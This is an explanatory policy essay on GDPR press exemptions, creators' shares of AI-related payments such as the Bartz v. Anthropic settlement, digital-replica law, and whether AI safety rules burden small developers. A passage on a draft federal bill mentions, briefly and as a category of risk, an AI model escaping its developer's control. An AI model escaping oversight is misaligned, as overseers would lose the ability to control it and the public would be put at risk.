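In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set limits on these choices in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*. The case concerned Lexbase, a Swedish database where anyone can pay to look up court judgments. A man convicted in 2011 had asked Lexbase to delete his record, which stayed online until February 2024. Under Swedish law, the company's press freedom certificate put the database outside the GDPR, so the man could complain only of defamation.

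The court held that a state can use Article 85 to exempt publishers only if their purposes are journalistic, academic, artistic or literary. To count as journalism, publishing must aim to inform the public, and the publisher must check its facts, follow the profession's ethical rules, and edit the material or at least follow an editorial policy. Lexbase appeared not to qualify, though the Swedish court has to confirm that.

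The judgment helps investigative reporters because the CJEU said that journalistic purposes include research before publication and even material the journalist decides not to use. Forbes's list should qualify easily because Forbes published its method and requested comment. A lone blogger may find it harder to show compliance with professional rules. But the ruling can't create an exemption that Hungary never enacted. The court also noted that Article 85 doesn't let states set aside the GDPR's chapter on remedies, so a wealthy claimant can still complain to the authority and sue at the same time.

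### The privacy interests on the other side

Rich people are data subjects too, and publicity can endanger them. The Hell owners told the authority that people with criminal records had appeared near their home after the September 2019 list. They later gave away their shares in the company, and blamed Forbes. Forbes replied that any link between its list and the criminals was speculative. The rulings don't settle whether there was a link, but a family in this position might sincerely want less attention, regardless of its view of journalists.

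The press can also harm people who have much less power. In May 2026 Hungary's data protection authority fined the newspaper publisher Blikk €70,300 over court reports involving sensitive data, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Blikk Kft* (2026). Three days earlier it had fined another publisher €140,500 in a case about an online map of people's personal data, according to the tracker's *Mediaworks Hungary Zrt* (2026). A complete exemption for anything labelled journalism would weaken such people's remedies. It might also have protected Lexbase, which charged people to search for others' convictions.

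### Telling a pretext from a good reason

One sign of whether a company is using privacy as a shield is whether it follows the rule it imposes on others. Apple did so only in part. It can argue that advertising based on its own records differs from combining records from many companies. That might justify a different prompt for its own apps, but it doesn't explain why users had to accept tracking twice in other companies' apps.

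It also helps to ask whether the company could protect the same people without blocking access to the data. Uber could remove passengers' names from ratings, and Facebook could have asked the NYU researchers to leave out details that identified ordinary users. A company that refuses to discuss such steps probably wants to keep the data for another reason. Consent also matters. The NYU volunteers had chosen to share their adverts, so Facebook couldn't claim to be protecting them from the researchers.

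When a person in the news makes a privacy claim, how much they want removed is better evidence that they are using the law as a shield than how wealthy they are. A family afraid of burglars has good reason to keep its address, photographs and children's names out of a magazine. Forbes had published no photographs of the Hell owners and named no children, but the owners still wanted their own names and the estimate of their wealth removed. A long series of overlapping lawsuits also suggests an attempt to wear the other side down, though a claimant who believes in the case may be just as persistent.

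None of these signs proves a motive, and a company may want both to protect its users and to hurt its rivals. Regulators don't always have to decide which mattered more. The French authority could fine Apple without showing that privacy was a pretext, because it had found that the second request wasn't needed to protect users.

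## Do stronger rights over AI training and digital likenesses reach the creators themselves?

Many proposals to protect artists from AI would give them new rights, such as the right to be paid when a company trains a model on their books, or to stop someone from cloning their voice. But a new right helps only the creators who still hold it when the money is paid out, and many will have signed it away by then in the contract that got them published, recorded or cast.

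### How a right passes from a creator to a company

An assignment transfers ownership of a right. A licence lets someone else use the work while the creator remains the owner, and an exclusive licence bars everyone else, often even the creator, from using it in the same way. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the Authors Guild, the American writers' association, explains that a publisher with an exclusive licence is the "legal owner" of the right to publish a book, and an author who earns royalties is its "beneficial owner". Both have a claim if someone copies the book unlawfully.

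In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Giblin and the novelist Cory Doctorow argue that stronger copyright often fails creators because a few companies control access to audiences, so creators have to accept their terms. When lawmakers add a right, those companies add a clause to their standard contracts that takes it. Giblin and Doctorow compare this to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies also take.

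The argument is weaker for a star whom several publishers want, or for a payment that never passes through the publisher. Competition could also return some of the value to creators as larger advances, so how much they keep has to be measured.

### Dividing $1.5 billion

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a good test because it shows how the book trade divides a payment that few contracts had anticipated, and many of the figures are public. Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies was not. The company then settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement therefore compensates rightsholders for piracy and doesn't establish a right to be paid for training.

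Judge Alsup defined the class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* as all "beneficial or legal copyright owners" of the listed books, which included publishers. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group, observed that nobody had asked for that exact definition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Authors and publishers then proposed splitting the money evenly for most books. They made this split an optional default because nobody could review every contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025).

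Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what remains for each book:

1. The fund contains $1.5 billion.
2. Fees, expenses, a reserve for administration and awards to the three plaintiffs take $122.5 million.
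3. The remaining $1,377.5 million covers 440,490 claimed books, or about $3,127 each.

What happens to the $3,127 depends on the author's contract.

| Book | Each author receives | Publisher receives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel in print, one author | $1,564 | $1,564 |
| Novel in print, two authors | $782 | $1,564 |
| Self-published, or rights returned to the author | $3,127 | $0 |
| Textbook, if the publisher's claim to 90% succeeds | $313 | $2,815 |

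A first instalment of $2,203.56 was due in the week of 23 November 2026 for each book whose claimants agreed on the split. The rest follows Anthropic's final payment, which was due in September 2027 until the company's stock market listing brought it forward.

Novelists did better here than Giblin and Doctorow's argument would suggest. Half is far more than an author's usual share of a book's price, often 10% to 15% for a hardback. But a publisher earns its share of a sale partly by editing, printing and distributing the book, and it did none of that work for this money. The even split follows a common contract clause on the proceeds of copyright lawsuits, so authors with that clause got what they had agreed to.

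### Authors who have to argue for their share

Textbook authors had no default split. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) leaves the division of their money to their contracts, which rarely address it. Albanese's *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (2026) reports that many publishers claimed 85% to 95%. The complaint came from Kim Pawlak, who runs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association and estimates that educational authors make up about a quarter of the class.

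If a quarter of the books were textbooks whose publishers kept 90% of the money, and authors and publishers split the money for every other book evenly, authors as a group would receive about 40% of the total, or $551 million. They would receive more if some authors had regained the rights to their books.

Pawlak's letter describes the advantage that Galanter attributed to repeat players. An author who raised her share from 10% to 50% would gain $1,251, enough to pay a $400-an-hour lawyer for about three hours. A publisher with 5,000 textbooks has $6.3 million at stake in the same change. It also wrote the contract and can reuse one legal argument for every book.

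Delay puts further pressure on authors. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website says a disputed book misses the first round of payments. If the parties can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and nobody can appeal. Publishers Weekly reports that Sage, an educational publisher, emailed authors that their share should match their royalty rate, 10% in the example quoted. The email also said they could face a delay if they didn't follow this advice. After TAA went to court, Sage agreed to send a new email.

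Many other wrong claims appear to have been mistakes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) collected reports of publishers claiming 50% or 100% of the payment for books whose rights had returned to the author, and 100% for books still in print. Writer Beware suspected poor records or a fault in the claims system, and several publishers, including HarperCollins and Kensington, corrected their claims. One author whose rights had returned in 2007 told reporters that she didn't think HarperCollins had tried to cheat her, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic’s payout, the NYT reports*. Authors still had to find the errors and supply the documents, and some found that their corrections didn't stay in the system.

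Others get nothing because their publisher never registered the copyright, which was a condition of joining the class. Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights* (2026) treats this as a failure by publishers, though the publishers lost their own half of the payment too. Macmillan has offered to pay affected authors what they lost. According to TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026), Macmillan has also moved to an even split for educational books. Organised pressure has therefore won some concessions that individual authors would have struggled to get.

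### What licensing deals pay

A judge has to approve a settlement but not a private licence. Companies rarely publish the terms of their AI licences, but two book deals show how much the treatment of authors can vary.

In November 2024, HarperCollins offered authors of selected non-fiction books $2,500 each to let an AI company train on their work for three years, which they could refuse. Press reports identified the company as Microsoft. HarperCollins would keep another $2,500. An author who accepted and paid her agent the usual 15% would keep $2,125, or $708 a year.

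Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024 for an initial fee of $10 million. Academics complained that nobody had consulted them or offered them a way to opt out. The publisher said authors would receive royalties under their contracts. Informa didn't publish a price per book, but if the $10 million were split equally among 50,000 books, each would earn $200, and an author with a 10% royalty would receive $20.

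The difference in consent most likely comes from the contracts the authors had already signed. Academic authors often assign their whole copyright to the publisher, which can then license the book without asking them. Trade authors usually grant only specific rights, such as print and e-book rights, so their publisher has good reason to ask before selling a new one. A new statutory right over AI training would probably follow the same pattern, unless the statute stopped publishers from taking it in advance.

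In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno. The labels agreed to license music to the two services and said that artists could choose whether to take part, but didn't publish the artists' share. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. That list doesn't include sound recordings, which labels usually own, and the promise covers what a model produces, not what it is trained on. An artist might therefore be able to keep her voice out of new songs but not her old recordings out of the training data.

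### Who would control a digital replica?

A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give everyone a federal right to control replicas of themselves. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, and that the House committee had not yet considered its own version. The latest recorded step came on 24 June, when the bill joined the list of those awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

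Its sponsors have included several limits on what people can sign away.

- **Living adults** can't assign the right, but they can license it, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). A licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years, as the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* summarises it.
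- **Minors** need a court's approval for a licence, which ends when they turn 18, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.
- **Heirs** can license or sell the right. It lasts ten years after death, and they can renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, if they show recent authorised public use.

The condition for renewal could work against families who want no replicas of a dead actor. If they keep the actor's voice and face out of public use, they could lose the right after ten years, while heirs who license the actor's image widely could keep it for decades.

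Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has been the bill's most persistent academic critic. *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, quotes her 2024 testimony to Congress: "No one should own another person." She objected that the two drafts then under discussion let a company own or control someone's voice and likeness forever. Later changes did not satisfy her, as the title of *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (Rothman, 2025) shows.

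The ban on assignment and the ten-year limit answer her objection to companies permanently owning the right during a person's lifetime, but they don't fully answer her objection to control. Suppose a record label puts an exclusive replica licence in its standard contract and lists the uses as new recordings, concerts and advertisements. A singer who signs at 19 is bound until she is 29. She still owns the right, but only the label can use it. She could argue that the description was too vague, but she would need to hire a lawyer and go to court.

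Rothman, in *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, found a related problem in an earlier version of the bill. It let a company with a recording artist's personal services contract sue over replicas of the artist, but left unclear whether a rights holder could sue the person depicted for using her own replica. Under such a law, a label could threaten to sue a singer for posting a demo made with her own cloned voice.

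The bill's takedown procedure could add to the pressure. Online platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid complaint. To get it restored, the person who posted it must sign a statement before a notary, under penalty of perjury, and agree to accept a lawsuit in federal court, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. A knowingly false statement carries a penalty of at least $25,000, and a false statement counts as knowing if the person failed to consider the legal points in good faith. A label's legal department could handle this easily, but a singer might give up. Still, the procedure improves on earlier drafts, which gave users no formal way to contest a removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation remains opposed, and Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship.

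### Why the performers' union supports the bill

SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, broadcasters and many recording artists, has supported the NO FAKES Act. It has a strong reason to do so, because its contracts bind only the companies that sign them, not a stranger who clones an actor's voice for a fraudulent advert. A federal right would apply to that stranger. In such cases the performer and the label want the same thing, and it may help the performer if the label can pay for the lawsuit.

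Rothman is more concerned with the company the performer works for. SAG-AFTRA can partly address that risk through bargaining. Its 2023 film and television contract, which followed a 118-day strike, required studios to get consent and pay for replicas. Performers outside the union don't have that protection, so the bill's own limits matter most for them.

Record companies and film studios have supported the bill too. One exchange fits Yandle's point that the supporters who profit from a rule care most about its details. In 2024, senators asked whether performers who license their replicas should have to be represented by a lawyer or union. Sheffner (2024), answering for the Motion Picture Association, called such a requirement "highly incongruous". The studios could reasonably worry that it would slow down routine contracts. But the Copyright Office, in a passage that the Authors Alliance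 quotes, has also called for safeguards, including a ban on assignment, limits on how long licences last and protection for minors. The current bill includes versions of all three.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's property right in a person's name and likeness to cover the voice. People can assign or license that right freely, and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. Letting the company sue makes enforcement easier, but the act doesn't stop a company from acquiring the right itself.

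California took the other approach in the same year with AB 2602, which regulates the contract. The law voids a clause that lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, but only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A studio can therefore still enforce a broad clause against an unrepresented actor if the clause spells out the uses. The NO FAKES Act would let the Tennessee law stand, according to Donaldson, so a singer in Nashville could have a federal right that she can't assign and a state right that she can.

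### Do paid licences shut out small developers?

Some critics argue that stronger training rights would help the largest AI companies, which can afford to pay. The prices make this plausible. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a book, a developer would pay $500 million to train on 100,000 books for three years. Lawsuits are an even greater risk. Anthropic faced theoretical damages of more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer, and settled for $1.5 billion. A start-up that had downloaded the same books could not have paid 1% of that. Large platforms can also train on what their own users post, under licences like the one Reddit's users grant.

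Some evidence points the other way. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer doesn't need a licence if it buys the books, though he is a trial judge and other courts can disagree. A hundred thousand second-hand copies at $10 each would cost $1 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Free material is also better than many people expected. In June 2025 a group of researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The Llama models were already about two years old or more, so the result shows that a small team can build a useful model this way, but not that it can match the leading ones.

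Many small developers adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch, so whoever trained the model has already covered the cost of the data. A licensing requirement would affect these small developers mostly through the price and choice of models.

How a licence is priced may therefore matter more than whether one exists. A flat price per book is a fixed cost, like the compliance costs of AI safety rules. A fee of 2% of revenue would cost a developer with sales of $1 million only $20,000. Collecting societies, which license the works of many creators at once, often charge music venues and broadcasters according to their size or income. A private publisher negotiating with Microsoft has no particular reason to offer such terms to a start-up.

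### Rights that a contract can't take away

If the contract is the problem, giving creators another right that they can sell won't solve it. The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive instead regulates what happens after they have signed. Its main provisions for authors and performers are these:

| Article | What creators get |
|---|---|
| 18 | Appropriate and proportionate pay when they license or transfer exclusive rights |
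| 19 | Information at least once a year about how others use their work and what it earns |
| 20 | More pay if the original sum turns out disproportionately low compared with later revenue |
| 21 | A voluntary procedure for settling disputes over Articles 19 and 20 |
| 22 | The right to take back exclusive rights that a company isn't using |

Under Article 23, contract terms that get around Articles 19, 20 and 21 are unenforceable. A publisher in the EU therefore can't avoid the duty to report AI income by having authors waive it.

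If an author sold a textbook for a flat €2,000 and her publisher later licenses that one book to an AI company for €50,000, she has a good claim under Article 20. But if the publisher licenses 50,000 books together for €10 million, her book accounts for €200, and she probably has no claim worth making. Article 20 works best for unexpected hits, while AI licences mostly cover works in bulk.

A German case shows how slow such claims can be, even for a hit film. Jost Vacano, the cameraman on the 1981 film *Das Boot*, received a flat fee of about 204,000 marks. Germany introduced a similar right to extra pay in 2002, and Vacano started suing in 2008. He won substantial sums in the lower courts, but Germany's highest civil court was still ruling on the dispute in 2021, when he was 87. Few freelancers would sue their main client for that long. According to the Directive's own preamble, creators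 are often reluctant to take their contractual partners to court, and Article 21's procedure is voluntary, so a publisher can refuse to take part.

Article 22 could help more with old books. In the Bartz settlement, an author who had recovered her rights before Anthropic's download in August 2022 could claim the full $3,127. If her publisher had let the book go out of print without returning the rights, she could expect half. The Authors Guild (2026) has asked publishers to give up their claims to such books voluntarily. An author with an effective right of revocation wouldn't need her publisher to agree, but she would have had to use it before there was any settlement money to claim.

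American law has a stronger version of this right, but authors must wait much longer to use it. They can end most copyright transfers after 35 years, whatever their contract says, unless they made the work as employees or under certain commissions. An author who assigned her rights in 2026 could not end the transfer until 2061.

### Paying creators directly

Another remedy is to pay creators without sending the money through the company that holds their rights. Under an unwaivable right to remuneration, an author or performer can transfer the work but not the claim to be paid for its use. A collecting society usually gathers the money from users and distributes it to creators.

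American digital radio shows how direct payment works, although the law there doesn't fully prevent artists from waiving their fixed shares. When a service such as Pandora plays a recording under the statutory licence, the law gives 50% of the fee to the owner of the recording, usually a label, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. A non-profit called SoundExchange pays the artist directly. If a recording earns $1,000, the featured artist receives $450, even if she still owes her label for an advance. On Spotify, which negotiates with labels, the artist's share depends on her contract. An artist with a 20% royalty would be credited with $200 of the same $1,000, and the label could keep all $200 until she had repaid the advance.

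That is the best evidence that drafting can overcome weak bargaining power, but it has limits. A label that expects artists to receive direct payments can offer smaller advances. Collecting societies have running costs and need records of who made what, which an AI company may not keep. It is also harder to tell which songs contributed to a model's output than which songs a radio service played. Dividing the money equally among works, as the Bartz settlement does, avoids that difficulty but pays the same amount for a famous book as for an obscure manual.

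Creators don't always welcome collective licensing. In 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed letting collecting societies license works for AI training on behalf of creators who had not joined them, unless those creators opted out. It withdrew the plan in early 2025 after artists' groups objected. Many wanted the power to refuse AI training, which a guaranteed payment doesn't give them.

Union contracts can cover both consent and pay, and they spare performers from negotiating alone, but they depend on the union's ability to stop work. Video game performers struck for about eleven months, from July 2024, before they secured terms on AI replicas. Novelists and most other freelance writers in the United States can't easily do the same, because competition law treats independent sellers who agree on prices as a cartel. The even split in the Bartz settlement may be the closest these writers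 have come to a collective agreement, and it applied only because a court had put them in the same class.

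## Do AI safety and transparency rules favour large developers over small ones?

A small AI company that has paid for its training data may also have to pay to show that its model is safe. Critics of AI regulation say that large developers welcome such rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Some large developers have asked for regulation, but on particular bills they have more often lobbied for weaker rules. California's main AI safety law exempts small developers from its most expensive duties. Small firms have more to fear from rules on particular uses of AI, from their customers' contracts, and from laws that would let officials decide which models a company may release.

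AI safety laws mainly protect the public, so a law that is expensive for small developers may still serve the people it was meant to protect. But lawmakers in California and the EU also included thresholds and exemptions to protect small developers, and these can fail to do so.

### The charge

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. He said he didn't want to slow down start-ups, but critics suspected that licensing would. These critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites both as examples of businesspeople whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests. Academics with no commercial stake make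 a similar argument. Dickinson warns that lawmakers who don't understand AI will seek advice from the dominant companies, which have the expertise but also an interest in what the law says.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a law requires testing, documentation and an outside audit that together cost $500,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million and 0.0005% for a firm with sales of $100 billion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a large firm can employ a compliance team, while a small one has to hire consultants or learn the work from scratch. Like other fixed costs, these help the large firm mainly if they leave fewer small firms in the market.

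Official estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are lower than the figures its opponents usually quote. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a high-risk system costing about €170,000 to build would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together add 5% to 9% to the system's cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites higher estimates of up to 17% of a system's cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system, which is a fifth of the revenue of a firm that takes in €2 million.

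The highest figures are for a firm that starts with no quality controls. A medical software company that already documents and tests its products would pay less. All these figures are forecasts, and most were made before the Act's text was final, so they can't show what firms have spent or how many have given up.

### What large developers ask for

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, one of them with a group. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that this was happening. One argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had not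 yet built a successful business from their products, which is no longer true of the leading developers.

In the same study, a former congressional staffer gave the most plausible version of the charge, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money catching up.

The experts were more concerned about how companies frame the debate. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Companies told officials, for instance, that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Abiri (2025) rejects that argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that national security calls for stronger oversight of AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

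*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a circular argument that companies make about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Companies call evaluations rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies, but too immature to support binding law. In 2024, for example, Anthropic cited the field's immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The paper doesn't claim that the tests are useless. A company could also sincerely hold both views, since a test may be good enough to guide the company's own decisions but too unreliable to justify a fine.

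The companies' positions on particular bills are more informative than their general statements:

- While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google asked lawmakers to leave open-source software out of it. They granted a partial exemption, which also helps small developers.
- Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended bill.
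- Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025. Trade associations whose members include Google and Meta opposed it.
- In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

A company that wanted to burden its small competitors would have had little reason to oppose SB 1047, which applied only to extremely expensive models. These positions fit the experts' fear of weak rules much better. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found the same emphasis in press coverage. They counted 249 instances of capture in 100 articles, and one of the most common arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. Their count does not show whether the companies' arguments changed the law.

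Companies don't necessarily win by supplying more technical material, either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study doesn't cover what lobbyists said in private meetings.

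### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

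Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. They might then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The bill would also override state laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards.

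Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies it had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. The draft is good evidence that a leading developer wanted to limit the government's power over its models, but poor evidence of a plan to exclude small competitors, because cheap audits and a high bar for blocking a model would also help those competitors.

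### How a toy safety law burdened small toymakers

Toy safety law is a better-documented example of unequal compliance costs. In 2007 the American toymaker Mattel recalled about two million toys because their paint contained too much lead. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required outside laboratories to test children's products for lead and other hazards. The requirement covered the whole industry, including people who carved wooden animals at home and had never had a recall.

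Some small makers reported quotes of up to $4,000 to test one toy. At that price, testing adds $40 to the cost of each toy if a maker sells 100 of them, and 0.4 cents if a company sells a million.

The Act also let manufacturers test products in their own laboratories if the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, found that these protected consumers at least as well as outside laboratories did. The laboratories had to be accredited, and their staff needed a confidential way to tell the Commission if managers tried to influence a result. In 2009 the Commission approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law. Any manufacturer could apply, but running an accredited laboratory makes sense only for a company with a great many products to test, so a competitor with three employees had to pay an outside laboratory.

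Small makers organised, the Commission postponed much of the testing, and in August 2011 Congress amended the law. A business could register for relief if it sold no more than $1 million of consumer products a year and no more than 7,500 units of the product it wanted relief for. It still had to meet the same limits on lead and other substances, and to get outside tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, small parts and unsafe cribs. But it could show compliance with many other rules more cheaply.

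The Act was meant to protect children, and its tests protected them from unsafe toys made by small firms as well as large ones. But Congress wrongly required every maker to prove safety in a way that suited mass production, and took three years to correct the mistake. Mattel gained from the laboratory clause, but that alone doesn't make the clause an example of regulatory capture.

### How AI laws treat small developers

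California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two size thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. The law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks of models they use internally. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

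For a developer at the revenue threshold, compliance costs of $500,000 a year would be 0.1% of sales. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents, regardless of their revenue. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Open-source developers can skip most of the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

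The table shows what these rules would require of a small developer in four situations.

| What the developer does | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an app on another company's model | Nothing | Depends on the use, with heavy duties for high-risk uses |
| Releases a modest general-purpose model | Nothing | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, with less for open source |
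| Trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Nothing | The above, plus systemic-risk duties |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on revenue of $20 million | Model reports and incident reports | The above, plus systemic-risk duties |

The small firms in the last two rows are unusual. Suppose a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ would cost $139 million. A well-funded start-up could reach the European threshold, but few start-ups could reach the Californian one.

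That will change if the thresholds stay where they are. If the price of computing halves every two years, 10²⁶ operations will cost about $17 million after six years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, therefore expects fixed thresholds to catch smaller and smaller firms, and would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Act lets the EU update its threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and the revenue test would protect small firms from the heaviest duties in the meantime.

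Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes multiplying it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently a model can act and one for how many people and systems it reaches. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would score 4 × 10²⁵ if its factors were 0.8 and 0.5, but only 10²³ if they were 0.1 and 0.01. The lower score might apply to a model that a small laboratory uses only for its own experiments. But a developer and a regulator could argue for months about whether a factor should be 0.1 or 0.3.

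Large parts of the AI Act apply regardless of the size of the model. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants is a provider of a high-risk system, just like a multinational. The Act gives small firms simpler forms, lower assessment fees and priority access to official test programmes. For breaches of the high-risk rules, it also caps their fines at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which is €300,000 for a firm with turnover of €10 million. The GDPR is stricter because it uses the higher figure for firms of all sizes. But the AI Act also uses the higher figure for developers of general-purpose models, so a small developer of such a model could in theory be fined €15 million.

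In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay helps small providers but leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for longer. The negotiators also agreed to extend some of the reliefs for small firms to companies with up to about 750 employees, which would give a ten-person firm and a 700-person competitor much of the same relief.

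India's data protection law reserves its heaviest duties for the largest data processors, an approach that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) praises.

### The federal bills

The US has no comparable federal law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table is inferred from how each bill would work.

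| Proposal | Who would test the models | Power over release | Likely difficulty for a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | Paying for audits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval first | Waiting for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them | Insuring against liability |

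The number of small developers these bills would cover depends on the bills' definitions. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set different duties for developers of different sizes, and its sponsors said it focused on the largest, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is the most ambitious power, and the one most likely to protect the leading companies by accident. The safety argument for it is that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people can check them.

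Suppose the regulator limited every company's growth to 20% a year on some measure of capability. If both grew at the limit, a leader at 100 and a challenger at 50 would reach 120 and 60 after a year, and the leader's score would stay double the challenger's for as long as the limit lasted. A limit that applied only to models above 100 would let the challenger catch up. The draft would leave such choices to the regulator.

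### Duties that arrive by contract

A developer below every threshold may still have to do much of the compliance work because its customers ask for it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components, setting out the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose models. A small company that supplies speech recognition for a bank's recruitment software would therefore have to help the software's provider comply.

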